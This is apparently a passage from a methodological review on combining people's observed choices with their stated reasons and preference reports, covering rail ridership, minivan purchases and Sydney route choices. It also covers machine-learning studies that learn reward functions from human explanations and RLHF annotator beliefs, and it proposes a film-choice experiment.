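Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, applied the method to a Japanese rail corridor with 26 trains a day. Four of the trains had high-grade cars, cost passengers no more than the others, and were always full. The operator wanted to know how many people would switch from buses and private cars if it upgraded more trains. The data included the real choices of 255 travellers who had an alternative to the mode they took. They also included 434 hypothetical choices by bus and car passengers, who ranked the three modes under scenarios such as 13 high-grade trains a day.

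The value of time is the amount a business traveller would pay to save an hour, calculated by dividing the weight on journey time by the weight on cost. The two kinds of choice produced different estimates of it.

| Data used | Value of an hour on a business trip |
|---|---|
| Real choices | about 1,500 yen |
| Hypothetical choices | about 400 yen |
| Both | about 560 yen |

These figures are rough, because none of the three weights on journey time differed reliably from zero. The log-likelihoods in the paper, which measure how well each model fits, can be used to test whether all the shared weights were equal. If they were equal, the test statistic would exceed 11.3 less than 1% of the time, and it is 14.3. But the usual form of the test treats every answer as independent, and the 434 answers came from only about 114 people, so the evidence against shared weights is weaker than it looks.

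The joint model forecast that increasing the number of high-grade trains from four to 13 would raise the railway's share of trips by 3.9 percentage points, to 77.4%, while cutting the rail journey time by 10% would add only 0.2 points. The model contains constants that force it to reproduce the current shares, so its prediction of 73.5% for the existing service, compared with the actual 73.6%, doesn't test the method. Testing it would require passenger counts from after an upgrade.

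Other studies did test their forecasts. Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity*, reviewed 29 papers that combined real and hypothetical choices. They name nine in which the joint model predicted better than separate models, though some of these tests used the same data as the fitting. One of the nine grew out of work by Brownstone, Bunch and Train (1999), who combined Californian households' real choices of car with hypothetical choices among petrol, electric, methanol and natural-gas vehicles in *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles*. These successes show that hypothetical choices can be useful even when people don't behave exactly as they say they would, but a list of successes doesn't show how often the method fails.

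### When both sources are wrong

Helveston and colleagues also point out that real choices can be misleading evidence of what people value. If expensive flats tend to be bright and nobody has recorded how much light each flat gets, tenants who pay more for light will seem not to mind high rent. The fitted weight on rent will then be too small, making every other attribute seem worth more money than it is. Only one of the 29 papers considered this problem.

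One study tested the pooling of survey and market data on simulated buyers, after the researchers had set how much each buyer truly valued each product attribute. In some simulations, the market data left out an attribute that was related to price. In others, the survey led buyers to overstate or understate what an attribute was worth to them. Pooling the two kinds of data could make the estimates better or worse, depending on how the two errors combined.

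Suppose a balcony is worth €100 a month to the tenant. If her real choices suggest €150 and her survey answers suggest €50, the pooled estimate may be close to €100. If both suggest €150, the pooled estimate will be too high, and the usual test for pooling won't detect the error because the two sources agree. The test can also reject pooling even though the weights are the same, when all the real choices come from only a few sets of options, as with cars on sale in a few model years.

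A tenant's reported weights can share an error with her fitted ones in the same way. But if she says that a balcony is worth €100 to her, that figure doesn't depend on whether anyone recorded the light, so her report could correct an error that would remain even with a thousand more leases from the same market.

### Reasons that minivan buyers ticked

General Motors has asked people for their motives on a larger scale than any of the experiments described so far. It regularly sends new car buyers a questionnaire that lists 78 possible reasons for the purchase, such as "Family oriented" or the space for luggage. *Reality Check*, by Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg, combined these real purchases with a survey of hypothetical ones. According to the 2008 draft, the data covered 6,870 people who had bought a minivan and ticked at least one reason. Another 199 people each made 12 hypothetical choices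 among minivans that differed in price, styling and brand.

One purchase per buyer is far too little data to estimate separate weights for each person. The model therefore assumes that people with similar characteristics have similar preferences, and estimates how the two are related. It groups the reasons into 25 blocks and lets each block raise or lower a buyer's liking for each brand. For example, buyers who ticked the warranty leaned strongly towards the brand with the industry's leading warranty, and those who ticked the country of origin leaned away from the five foreign brands. The people in the survey gave no reasons, so the model estimated their likely reasons from their choices.

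The draft reports how well two models explained the purchases used in the fitting. The model based on both sources gave the minivan that a buyer had bought a typical probability of 13.5%, while a model based only on hypothetical choices gave it 6.8%. Picking at random among the 12 minivans on the market would give 8.3%, so the hypothetical choices alone did worse than chance. The published abstract reports a harder test, on purchases held out of the fitting. The joint model predicted these better than the hypothetical choices alone did, and better than a model that left out the buyers' characteristics.

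This second comparison is close to the test that the proposal needs, because 25 of the 27 characteristics were reasons for purchase. But it has a serious weakness, which is that buyers ticked their reasons after they had bought the minivan. A man who chose a brand for its looks may have ticked the warranty because the dealer talked about it, or because it made the purchase seem sensible. His answer would then help identify which minivan he bought, even though the warranty wasn't his reason for buying it. Such answers also aren't available to a forecaster trying to predict a purchase before it happens. A more informative test would be whether the reasons people gave for buying one car predicted the next one they bought.

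The abstract also gives no comparison with a model fitted only to real purchases. It therefore shows that adding purchase data improves on a survey alone, which is useful to a car maker that has a survey. It doesn't show whether adding a survey would help someone who already has purchase data.

Reports can also help without describing anyone's motives. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden (2002), in *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data*, combined real travel choices with people's ratings of the service. They treated the ratings as signs of qualities that nobody had measured directly, which might include comfort. A traveller's rating shows how comfortable she thinks the train is, and her choices show how much comfort matters. This requires less self-knowledge than explaining her motives, because she only has to describe the train.

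### People who say they ignored an attribute

If the tenant says she ignored the commute, the obvious way to use her statement is to set her weight on commute to zero. Hess and Hensher (2010), in *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*, tested whether this is right. In their data, 205 people in Sydney each chose 16 times between their current route and two hypothetical ones. The routes differed in time in free-flowing traffic, time in slow traffic, unpredictability of journey time, running costs and tolls. After the last choice, people indicated which attributes they had ignored.

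Hess and Hensher fitted separate weights for people who said they had ignored an attribute and for everyone else, rather than assuming that the first group gave it a weight of zero. They also looked for people whose choices alone suggested a weight close to zero. The table gives the results.

| Attribute | Said they ignored it | Average weight of those people, compared with everyone else's | Number of them whose choices also suggested they ignored it |
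|---|---|---|---|
| Time in free-flowing traffic | 26 people | 95% | 6 |
| Time in slow traffic | 32 | 59% | 0 |
| Running costs | 59 | 49% | 7 |
| Tolls | 18 | 37% | 1 |
| Unpredictability | 61 | 94% | 19 |

For each of the five attributes, people who said they had ignored it still gave it an average weight reliably different from zero. For slow traffic, running costs and tolls, that weight was also reliably smaller than other people's. So people who say "I ignored the toll" seem to mean that they gave it less weight, and the statement is usually false if taken literally. For the other two attributes, the researchers learned almost nothing from the statement. Among those who said they had ignored unpredictability, 31% appeared from their choices to have done so, compared with 28% of those who made no such claim.

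Hess and Hensher suggest that people may have said they "ignored" an attribute when they cared a little about it, or when they ignored it in only some of the 16 choices. They recommend asking after every choice to help tell these explanations apart. The tenant might well ignore a two-minute difference in the commute but reject a flat over a forty-minute difference.

Using the statements improved the fit by more than chance would explain, but only slightly. The typical probability the model gave to the route a person took rose from 54.8% to 55.3%. Grouping people by what their choices suggested raised it to 56.2%, and the fitted weights of those who seemed to have ignored an attribute were then indistinguishable from zero. Hess and Hensher take this as a sign that the inferred groups may be more accurate than the stated ones.

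That comparison unfairly favours the inferred groups, because the researchers sorted people by their choices and then measured how well the groups explained the same choices. They put people whose weights looked like zero in the ignoring group, so it's not surprising that the group's weights came out near zero when they fitted them again. They also say that the cut-off for joining the group was rather arbitrary. A fair test would form both kinds of group from, say, the first ten choices and see which better predicted the last six.

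They also mention unfinished work by Washington and Rose that used the statements as a starting assumption, then revised it using the choices. There, the weights on attributes that people said they had ignored were not reliably different from zero. This conflicts with the Sydney results, although starting from an assumption near zero makes a result near zero more likely.

In the meantime, an analyst can treat a tenant's statement that she ignored the commute as a sign that she gave it less weight, and use data from many people to estimate how much less. Suppose tenants who say this turn out to give the commute half the usual weight. If the usual weight is 1, and two flats of equal size differ by 0.5 on commute, the predicted chance that such a tenant takes the flat with the better commute is 56%. Taking her statement literally, with a weight of zero, would give 50%, and disregarding it, with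 the usual weight, would give 62%.

Researchers can also record what people look at while they choose. Johnson, Hardie and colleagues did this in *Observing Unobserved Heterogeneity*, without interrupting people, and added the records to the standard choice model. This improved the model's predictions of choices that had not been used to fit it, which is a stronger result than the better fit in the Sydney study. The doctors who judged how much they had used each fact about a patient seemed to be describing what they had looked at. If a computer can record that directly, analysts have less need to ask.

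### When adding a reported weight reduces the error

The simplest kind of report is a rating of how much each attribute matters. Market researchers can turn these ratings into a utility function without observing any choices, or combine them with weights fitted to a few choices. Cash and Oppenheimer found that reported weights predicted choices made a day or so later almost as well as weights fitted to 14 choices. They didn't test the combination, but some algebra shows when it should predict better than choices alone.

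Suppose an analyst has two independent estimates of one of the tenant's weights. The estimate from her choices is right on average and has a variance of c, meaning that its squared error averages c. The estimate from her report has a variance of r, and also a bias of b: if she gave the report many times over, the average answer would still be off by b. An analyst who doesn't know about the bias will rely on each estimate in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The result is

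combined estimate = (r × estimate from choices + c × estimate from report) / (c + r)

Its average squared error has one part from random error and one from the bias:

c × r / (c + r) + b² × c² / (c + r)²

The analyst gains from the report if this is less than c, the squared error from choices alone. Dividing both sides by c and rearranging leaves a simple condition:

b² < c + r

For example, suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the estimate from choices and 0.1 in the report. Then c is 0.04 and r is 0.01, so the report helps if its bias is below the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22. The table shows the typical error, which is the square root of the average squared error.

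| Bias of the report | Choices alone | Report alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

With a bias of 0.2, the report is a worse guide than her choices, but combining the two still improves the estimate. The combination gives the report 80% of the weight because its random error is smaller, which is why the estimate worsens so quickly when the bias rises to 0.3.

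The limit on bias gets tighter as the analyst sees more of the tenant's choices. If four times as many choices cut the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1, the report must have a bias below about 0.14 to be worth adding. Adding a report with a bias of 0.2 would therefore cut the typical error from 0.20 to 0.18 for an analyst who had seen only a few choices, but raise it from 0.10 to 0.12 for one who had seen four times as many.

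Cash and Oppenheimer's figures give a very rough estimate of how much bias is tolerable in practice. On a scale where measured weights have a variance of 1, the repeat correlation of 0.47 for fitted weights implies a c of about 0.53, and the 0.76 for reported weights implies an r of about 0.24. Reports would then help unless their bias exceeded about 0.88 on that scale, which would be a very large mistake. With only 14 choices, almost any sincere report should help. If a longer record cut c to a tenth of its value, the limit would fall to about 0.54.

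An analyst who knows the bias will be more accurate on average by combining the report with the choices than by using the choices alone. After subtracting b from the report, the average squared error is c × r / (c + r), which is always smaller than c. An analyst can't realistically know the exact bias of one person's report, but knowing how large such biases tend to be is enough. Suppose people's biases average out to zero across the population and have a variance of B. The analyst can then treat the report as having a variance of r + B. If biases are typically around 0.3, B is 0.09 and the report gets about 29% of the weight instead of 80%. The typical error across many tenants is then 0.17, compared with 0.20 from choices alone. With the same bias of 0.3, the analyst who took the reports at face value did worse than choices alone.

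A biased report does harm mainly when the analyst trusts it too much. To find B, researchers need people who have reported their weights and have also made enough varied choices to make those weights clear. Some biases are likely to point the same way for everyone, such as overstating how much one wants to help others, so researchers should subtract the average bias before calculating the spread.

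The algebra assumes that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated and that the tenant's choices are right on average. The errors will be related if she infers her weights from the flats she remembers taking. If something has distorted her choices, such as the large photographs of living rooms, the limit on b no longer applies, and a report with the opposite bias would help more than an accurate one.

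### Why stable answers need not be accurate

The formula requires r, the random error in a person's report, and the natural way to measure it is to ask the same question twice. Falk, Henkel and colleagues (2025) argue in their working paper, *Limited Self-knowledge and Survey Response Behavior*, that this can badly mislead, because someone who knows nothing about herself may give the same answer every time.

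In their model, each person has a true level of some characteristic, such as willingness to take risks. When she looks inward, she gets a noisy signal of that level. She also knows roughly what people in general are like. She wants to answer accurately, so she gives a weighted average of the two:

answer = (population average + τ × signal) / (1 + τ)

τ (tau) stands for a respondent's self-knowledge, and a higher τ means a more precise signal. The respondent answers every question with the population average if τ is zero and reports the truth if τ is very large.

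Suppose the population average is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, her true level is 8, and people's true levels have a variance of 1. The table shows how she would answer for three values of τ. The third column shows how much her answers vary when someone repeatedly asks her the same question. The fourth shows how much her typical answers vary from one characteristic to another.

| Self-knowledge (τ) | Average answer when the truth is 8 | Variance when the question is repeated | Variance between characteristics |
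|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

The first and last respondents are equally consistent over time, but one of them barely departs from what she believes about people in general. The fourth column distinguishes them. Dividing it by the third gives exactly τ, so an analyst can estimate self-knowledge from answers alone. This works even if people misjudge how well they know themselves, because a person who trusts her signal too much increases both variances by the same factor.

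Falk and colleagues first tested the method on a question with a right answer: how many dots are in an image. They showed 297 people 15 images, four times each, and paid them for judging the number. Some people saw each image clearly for 7.5 seconds, and others saw it faintly for half a second. Estimates of τ, based only on the pattern of people's answers, averaged 3.82 in the first group and 1.86 in the second. Across both groups, reports accounted for 40% of the variation in the true numbers among people above the median τ and 11% among those below it.

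They then surveyed 740 people in Germany twice, a week apart. To estimate τ, they used 15 standard personality questions, each asked again in slightly different words. Participants also rated how willing they were to take risks and to give to good causes. They then chose between a lottery and a certain payment, and divided €1 between themselves and a charity for children with cancer. The table shows how much of the variation in these choices the ratings explained.

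| Behaviour | Everyone | Upper half on estimated τ | Lower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to the charity | 23% | 36% | 13% |
| Choices about the lottery | 0.8% | 2.6% | 0.1% |

Morris and colleagues found that tests of attention and a questionnaire about self-insight didn't identify the people who reported their weights well. A measure based on questions unrelated to charity or lotteries does seem to pick out better reporters. The relation between ratings and behaviour was stronger among people in the upper half on this measure for all ten kinds of behaviour in the survey, including smoking, owning shares and volunteering. No other method the researchers tried did this, and passing one common attention check went with a weaker relation for eight of the ten.

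The same pattern appeared in a long-running German panel study of more than 21,000 people, where answers to a general question about risk were more closely related to investments, smoking and performance pay among people with a higher estimated τ. In the lottery data, however, people's general statements about risk barely predicted what they would do with a small gamble, even among those who seemed self-aware. They may know themselves well but treat a €1 bet differently from a career.

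An analyst who accepts the model can also use τ to judge how far to trust an answer. If true levels have a variance of σ² across the population, the variance that remains after hearing a respondent's answer is σ² / (1 + τ). With a τ of 4, the report removes 80% of the initial variance, and with a τ of 0.1 it removes only 9%. The analyst could start with an estimate based on the report, along with its remaining variance, and then revise it using the respondent's choices.

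However, the model does not allow for a person who is consistently wrong about herself in her own way. It assumes that her signal is correct on average and that she draws a new one for each answer. Falk and colleagues show that the method still works with certain forms of self-flattery and odd uses of the scale, but only under specific assumptions. For example, a tenant might be convinced for years that she cares greatly about short commutes and not at all about space, and be wrong about both. Because her answers hardly change from week to week and differ sharply between attributes, the estimator would give her a high τ. It can identify people who fall back on an average answer, but to catch her mistake the analyst would still have to look at the flats she rents.

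## Machine-learning experiments that combine explanations with behaviour

A record of the flats a tenant has rented can reveal her mistakes about herself, and her explanation can settle questions that the record leaves open. AI researchers have built systems that learn reward functions from both kinds of evidence, and have measured how well those reward functions work. What the results mean for self-explanations depends on who wrote the explanations, and in most of these experiments they were not written by people explaining their own choices.

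### One reward function and two kinds of evidence

The general method is the one an analyst would use on the tenant's choices and statements. It assumes that a single reward function, R, lies behind both, and Bayes' rule combines them:

P(R | choices, words) ∝ P(R) × P(choices | R) × P(words | R)

Here P(R) is how plausible R was before any data arrived, P(choices | R) usually comes from the choice formula, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Some systems use a joint loss instead. A loss is a number that rises as a model's predictions get worse, and the system searches for the R with the lowest total:

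total loss = (1 − β) × loss on choices + β × loss on explanations

If each loss is the negative logarithm of a probability and every R starts out equally probable, setting β to 0.5 gives the R that is most probable under Bayes' rule. Setting β to 0.2 gives explanations a quarter of the weight of choices.

The hard part is estimating P(words | R), the probability that someone with reward function R would say these words. A guide who knows the right weights and wants to help will name the largest ones, but a tenant who has just signed a lease may name whatever the rental agent praised. A system designed for guides will therefore rely too much on the tenant's explanation.

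### Teachers who already know the right answer

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compared two kinds of statement an expert might make to someone learning to pick mushrooms. An instruction names an action, such as "pick the spotted red one". A description gives the value of a feature, such as "blue is worth −2". In each patch, the learner chose among three of the nine kinds of mushroom.

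Which remark is better depends on how long the learner will have to manage alone. If the learner is going to make H choices after hearing a remark, the remark is worth

(1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in later patches

With an H of 1, only the present patch counts, and an instruction gets the learner the best mushroom there. But each kind of mushroom appears in only a third of patches, and a learner whose instruction doesn't apply picks at random. A description of blue mushrooms helps wherever there is a blue one, so descriptions do better as H grows. "Take flat A" is likewise enough for an assistant that will book one flat, but an assistant that will handle the tenant's next ten moves needs to know that space matters more to her than travel. A self-explanation is a kind of description, so it could be valuable in new situations.

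In the experiment, 99 participants acted as guides and each advised 28 tourists, choosing every remark from a menu. They mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit one patch, and descriptions to those who would visit two or four. A program then used Bayes' rule to work out which values would have made each remark helpful. Choices based on its estimates earned an average of 0.94 points each in later patches, compared with 0.79 for a program that took the remarks literally. When the program then learned by trial and error, its regret over 25 choices was 9.55 points, compared with 12.14 for a learner that had received no advice.

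That is 21% less regret than with no help at all. The unaided learner never watched a guide pick mushrooms, so the experiment doesn't show how much a remark adds to what a learner could infer from a guide's choices. The guides also didn't need to introspect, because the experiment had taught them what each feature was worth. The model predicted that guides would exaggerate, for example by saying spots were worth 2 when they were worth 1, because this could steer tourists better. In practice, the guides often preferred the true statement.

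*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) did add explanations to choices. Its system used the joint loss with a β of 0.5. For each pair of mushrooms, people said which was better overall, which was better on each feature, and which features had mattered to their decision. The system treated any feature a person left out as irrelevant, and created new training examples by swapping that feature between the two mushrooms while keeping the same winner. If two mushrooms differ on six features and the person mentions one, swapping the other five in every combination turns one answer into 32 comparisons.

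The first tests used simulated users who always answered correctly. The system learned accurate reward functions from fewer comparisons than a system that had only the users' choices, especially when just one of the six features mattered to the user. The article plots these gains but gives no numbers for them. Peng and colleagues then tried descriptions that people had written in an earlier experiment about booking flights, and these also had some advantage over choices alone. Those people were describing preferences that researchers had assigned to them. One wrote, "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", which few real travellers would say.

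Finally, 36 people each judged 30 pairs of mushrooms, 12 for each type of question. They had learned to calculate a mushroom's score from a reward function, and the researchers gave them six such functions to apply. The advantage over choices alone appeared again. Describing the important features did not make people reliably slower or more frustrated than just choosing, although groups of 12 are too small to rule out a real difference.

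In these results, accurate reasons let the system learn more from a few comparisons. But the results also depend on a rule that treats unmentioned features as irrelevant, which is riskier with ordinary explanations. Suppose the tenant takes flat A, which is larger than flat B but further from work, and mentions only size. The system adds a copy of the choice in which A is also nearer to work. She takes A in both examples, although the commute favours A in one and B in the other, so the best-fitting weight on commute is zero. If she mentions only size every time, the system will forecast that she is equally likely to take either of two flats of equal size that differ by 0.5 on commute. If her true weight on commute is 1, she will take the one with the better commute 62% of the time.

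Hess and Hensher's drivers gave clear weight even to attributes they said they had ignored. Failing to mention an attribute is even weaker evidence that a person gives it no weight. Peng's participants could safely leave out a feature because the reward functions they were applying gave some features a weight of zero.

### Explanations that a machine writes

Other systems generate explanations and have people judge them. *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a driver who always stops for pedestrians walking dogs. These demonstrations fit a rule of stopping for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. More demonstrations of the same kind cannot show whether the driver would stop for a dog on its own.

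The REVEALE framework displays how much each feature contributes to the learned reward in a given situation. The demonstrator approves or rejects this explanation. After a rejection, the system shows explanations from two other reward functions that fit the demonstrations, and the demonstrator picks the closer one. In the dog example, an explanation that gives dogs almost no weight would reveal the problem before the car encountered a stray dog.

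Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five small simulated worlds that contained things missing from the demonstrations, such as lava or a dog without an owner. For the simpler reward functions, the system received 256 demonstrations and 64 judgements between pairs of explanations. It predicted the demonstrator's preferred routes more accurately than a system given only demonstrations, which stopped improving after 128 demonstrations even when given 2,048. This result makes the proposal attractive because explanations helped in changed situations where more behaviour of the same kind did not.

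However, nobody in the experiment had to understand their own motives. Mahmud and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator's feedback was accurate, so the result shows how much correct judgements would help. It also shows that a correct explanation can be incomplete. One version of the system, which displayed only the size of each feature's influence, identified lava and dogs as important but couldn't determine whether they raised or lowered the reward. Similarly, a tenant who says "It was the neighbours" hasn't said whether the neighbours were a benefit or a drawback.

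In *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) had robots give explanations to real people. Each of 135 participants commanded three simulated scouts looking for a safe path across a map. The game assigned the commander priorities among four goals, such as saving time and collecting resources, that were hidden from the scouts. The scouts proposed routes, the commander accepted or rejected each one, and a program estimated the priorities from those decisions.

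One group saw only the proposals. A second group also saw a brief explanation, such as that a route was among the best 1% for saving time. A third saw a fuller account of gains and costs. By the end of the game, the rank correlation between the estimated and true priorities was about 0.2 in the first group, 0.4 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Ignoring ties, this corresponds to ordering 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs of goals correctly. The difference between brief and full explanations was not reliable.

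The program learned in the same way in all three groups, so the improvement must have come from the commanders' answers. A commander who accepts a route "for saving time" is close to saying that time matters, whereas one who accepts an unexplained line on a map may have liked it for several reasons. An assistant could similarly propose flat B "because it shortens your commute" and record whether the tenant agrees. But the commanders' priorities stayed on the screen during the experiment, while a tenant would have to know her own. She might also agree because the reason sounded sensible.

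### What annotators believe about the system

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a system is trained on people's comparisons of outputs. These comparisons depend on people's beliefs about the system's abilities as well as their values. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. An annotator who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, while one who expects it to make mistakes will prefer the inland road, even if both care equally about speed and safety.

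To check that beliefs affect people's comparisons, the researchers randomly assigned participants to watch a video of the car driving well, a video of it drifting and crashing, or no video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips, each with one clip of faster driving and one of more cautious driving. After excluding inattentive participants and balancing the groups, the researchers had 46 people in each. Those who saw crashes favoured caution more than those who saw good driving, but the effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from those who saw no video. The analysis also used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

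An analyst with only the comparisons might conclude that the people who had seen crashes prefer slow driving. A car trained on that conclusion would stay slow even after its driving improved. A reason such as "I don't trust it near pedestrians" would suggest a belief about the car instead. Participants who saw a video wrote comments about the car immediately afterwards, and GPT-4 rated the comments of those who had seen crashes as more negative. So the comments contained information about a belief that influenced later choices. Dandekar and colleagues used the comments only to check that the videos had worked, and did not fit a reward function to them.

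They also ran a simulation that varied how wrong an annotator was about how often an agent moved at random. The simulated agent crossed a grid with cliffs, and a fixed share of its moves was random. A simulated annotator compared the agent's paths while assuming a share that could differ from the true one. The table gives the average total reward after training.

| Share of random moves the annotator assumed | No random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
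|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the 10% column, an annotator who wrongly assumed perfect control did better than one whose belief was correct, and in the first column a belief of 50% did less harm than a belief of 30%. Larger errors therefore didn't always do more harm, and no single level of error marks the point where feedback becomes harmful.

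Dandekar and colleagues prove a bound for a simpler case. If the annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. With a γ of 0.9, an error of 1 point could make the agent lose as much as 10 points. But the error has no effect unless it is large enough to make a worse action look like the best one.

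### People's own choices and statements they approve

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) came closer to testing the proposal, because its participants chose by their own values. Each participant made 20 choices. In one experiment, 450 people decided which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people said which of two films they would rather watch.

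The options differed in too many ways to fit a weight to each, so the researchers had a language model write reasons for choosing either option in many pairs and then condense the reasons into ten attributes. These included emotional depth and humour for films, and privacy and respect for tradition for dilemmas. The language model also judged which options had more of each attribute, and the researchers used those judgements to locate the attributes in a numerical representation of the options.

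One group only made choices. For the other two groups, the program followed each choice with three statements about what it had inferred, for instance that the person loves emotional films. It picked the three attributes on which the options differed most. People in one group could accept or remove each statement. In the other group, they could move it along a five-step scale from "love" to "skip". The program averaged the responses into a stated weight for each attribute, and then looked for weights that explained the choices without moving far from the stated ones. For each attribute, it added this penalty to the loss on choices:

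(μ / 2) × (weight − stated weight)²

A higher μ means more trust in the statements. To test the result, the researchers left out each of a person's choices in turn and predicted it from the rest. The table shows how many percentage points the statements added to accuracy, compared with using choices alone with the same ten attributes.

| What people could do with the statements | Moral dilemmas | Films |
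|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove them | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Move them along the scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The three gains are statistically reliable, but the loss is not. Even the largest gain is one more correct prediction in about 22 choices. With the live experiment's settings, the statements helped most when the program had seen only a few choices, and the two models became about equally accurate as it saw more. The error formula for combining reports with choices predicts this pattern.

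When people compared two summaries of their tastes, they tended to prefer the one that used their statements to the one that used only their choices. This was true even in the film group that accepted or removed statements, where accuracy didn't improve. A person's approval of a profile is therefore poor evidence that it will predict what they do, though the profile could still describe tastes they endorse.

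The language model's list of attributes seems to have helped more than people's comments on it. In the group that only made choices, fitting weights to the ten named attributes predicted held-out choices better than fitting them to ten random combinations of the numbers that represented each option, by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random combinations are easy to beat, but Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried the ten combinations along which the options vary most, a standard statistical method that needs no language. The named attributes did better than these on dilemmas and about the same on films. General knowledge of the reasons people give can thus be useful even when nobody explains a choice, much as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders could predict some effects from shared theories.

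It is also unclear how much the gains from the statements depended on self-knowledge. The program derived each statement from the choice the person had just made. Someone who accepted every statement would only be giving the program a summary of choices it already had, but that summary can still make an estimate based on 19 choices more stable. A comparison group in which a computer accepted every statement would show how much the participants' judgement added. The difference between dilemmas and films suggests that a summary alone doesn't always help.

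The statements might also have changed the choices. A person who has just agreed that she loves emotional films may pick another one to be consistent. The model given her statements would then predict her later choices better partly because the statements had influenced them. Because all 20 choices came from one session, the experiment doesn't show whether the estimate would be accurate in new situations.

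Participants also could not name a motive outside the ten attributes. "My sister recommended it" would have given the program new information about a choice of film, but they had nowhere to enter it. However, people may find it easier to judge a statement than to write one, as doctors did when they recognised their own prescribing charts.

### How much error the gain can survive

None of these experiments with human participants gradually reduced the accuracy of explanations to find the point where they stop helping. Simple calculations show why that point depends on the learning system as well as the person.

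REVEALE's version for weighted sums discards every reward function that conflicts with any of the demonstrator's answers. Mahmud and colleagues show that each answer about a random pair of explanations removes half of the remaining candidates on average, so seven answers remove more than 99% of them. But if each answer has an independent 90% chance of being right, the true reward function survives all seven only 48% of the time. The version for neural networks makes conflicting candidates less probable instead of discarding them, so later answers can undo a mistake.

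Even a system that allows for mistakes can underestimate how common they are. Suppose two motives are equally likely, the person names one, and the analyst gives that motive a probability of 90%. Score the analyst by the logarithm of the probability given to the true motive, so that confident mistakes cost a lot. Saying 50% every time scores log 0.5. If people name the right motive with probability a, the analyst does better by listening to them only if

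a × log 0.9 + (1 − a) × log 0.1 > log 0.5

This requires a to be above 73%. The table gives the limit for other levels of trust.

| Probability the analyst gives to the motive a person names | Share of reports that must be right for them to help |
|---|---|
| 60% | 55% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 99% | 85% |

Reports people give of their own motives are useful if they are right more than half the time and the analyst trusts them as much as their accuracy warrants. But an analyst who is nearly certain of the reports can do worse than with no reports at all, even when four in five are right.

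In the experiment on dilemmas, the live program gave too much weight to people's statements. It used a μ of 2, but when Wojtowicz and colleagues later searched for the value that predicted best, they nearly always found one between 0.01 and 1. Since 1 / μ is the assumed variance of the statements, these values imply at least twice as much variance as the live program assumed. Researchers could study wrong explanations more directly by corrupting a growing share of them, as Wu did with recorded choices.

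### A direct test of the proposal

Mahmud and colleagues ran tests in changed situations but assumed that the feedback was correct. Wojtowicz and colleagues used people's own values, but a program worded the statements, and the test choices came from the same session. The proposal needs an experiment that combines real choices, people's own words and new situations.

The experiment could use films, and participants would watch one of the films they choose so that their choices have consequences. In the first session, every pair would offer nearly the same trade-off, with the better-reviewed film always longer by about the same amount. The choices therefore couldn't determine how much a person cares about reviews relative to length. A random half of the participants would also explain a random half of their choices. Straight after making each of these choices, they would say which film they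 had picked and then explain why in their own words.

A few days later, everyone would choose among films that break the link between length and reviews, including short ones with excellent reviews and pairs of equal length. Nobody would give reasons this time. The analyst would have to record predictions of these choices beforehand, using only data from the first session. This would avoid the problem with the minivan buyers, whose reasons may have helped to identify a purchase they had already made. Comparing the two halves of the sample would also show whether giving reasons had changed what people chose.

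The analyst should make several forecasts for each person who explained, adding different evidence to the same first choices.

| Evidence added to the first choices | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How far choices alone can go |
| The person's own explanations | Whether annotated choices predict better |
| Explanations by another participant who chose the same films | Whether the gain needs this person's reasons or only typical ones |
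| Explanations that a language model writes after seeing the choices | Whether anyone has to ask the person at all |
| More choices, taking as long to make as the explanations took to write | Whether asking for reasons is worth the time |

The last row would need a further group of participants, because the people who explained will have spent the time writing.

The forecasts should be probabilities, because counting correct predictions can hide important differences between sets of weights. For example, two of the sets that fitted the tenant's early record always predict the same choice between flats of equal size, but one gives a 62% chance that she will make that choice and the other gives 73%.

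The gain from adding explanations may be small. In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the smallest reliable improvement was 0.17 of the standard deviation between participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, a study needs about 270 people who explain their choices, by the usual power formula. Researchers should use a separate pilot group to set how much weight the system gives explanations, so that the main result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of β or μ.

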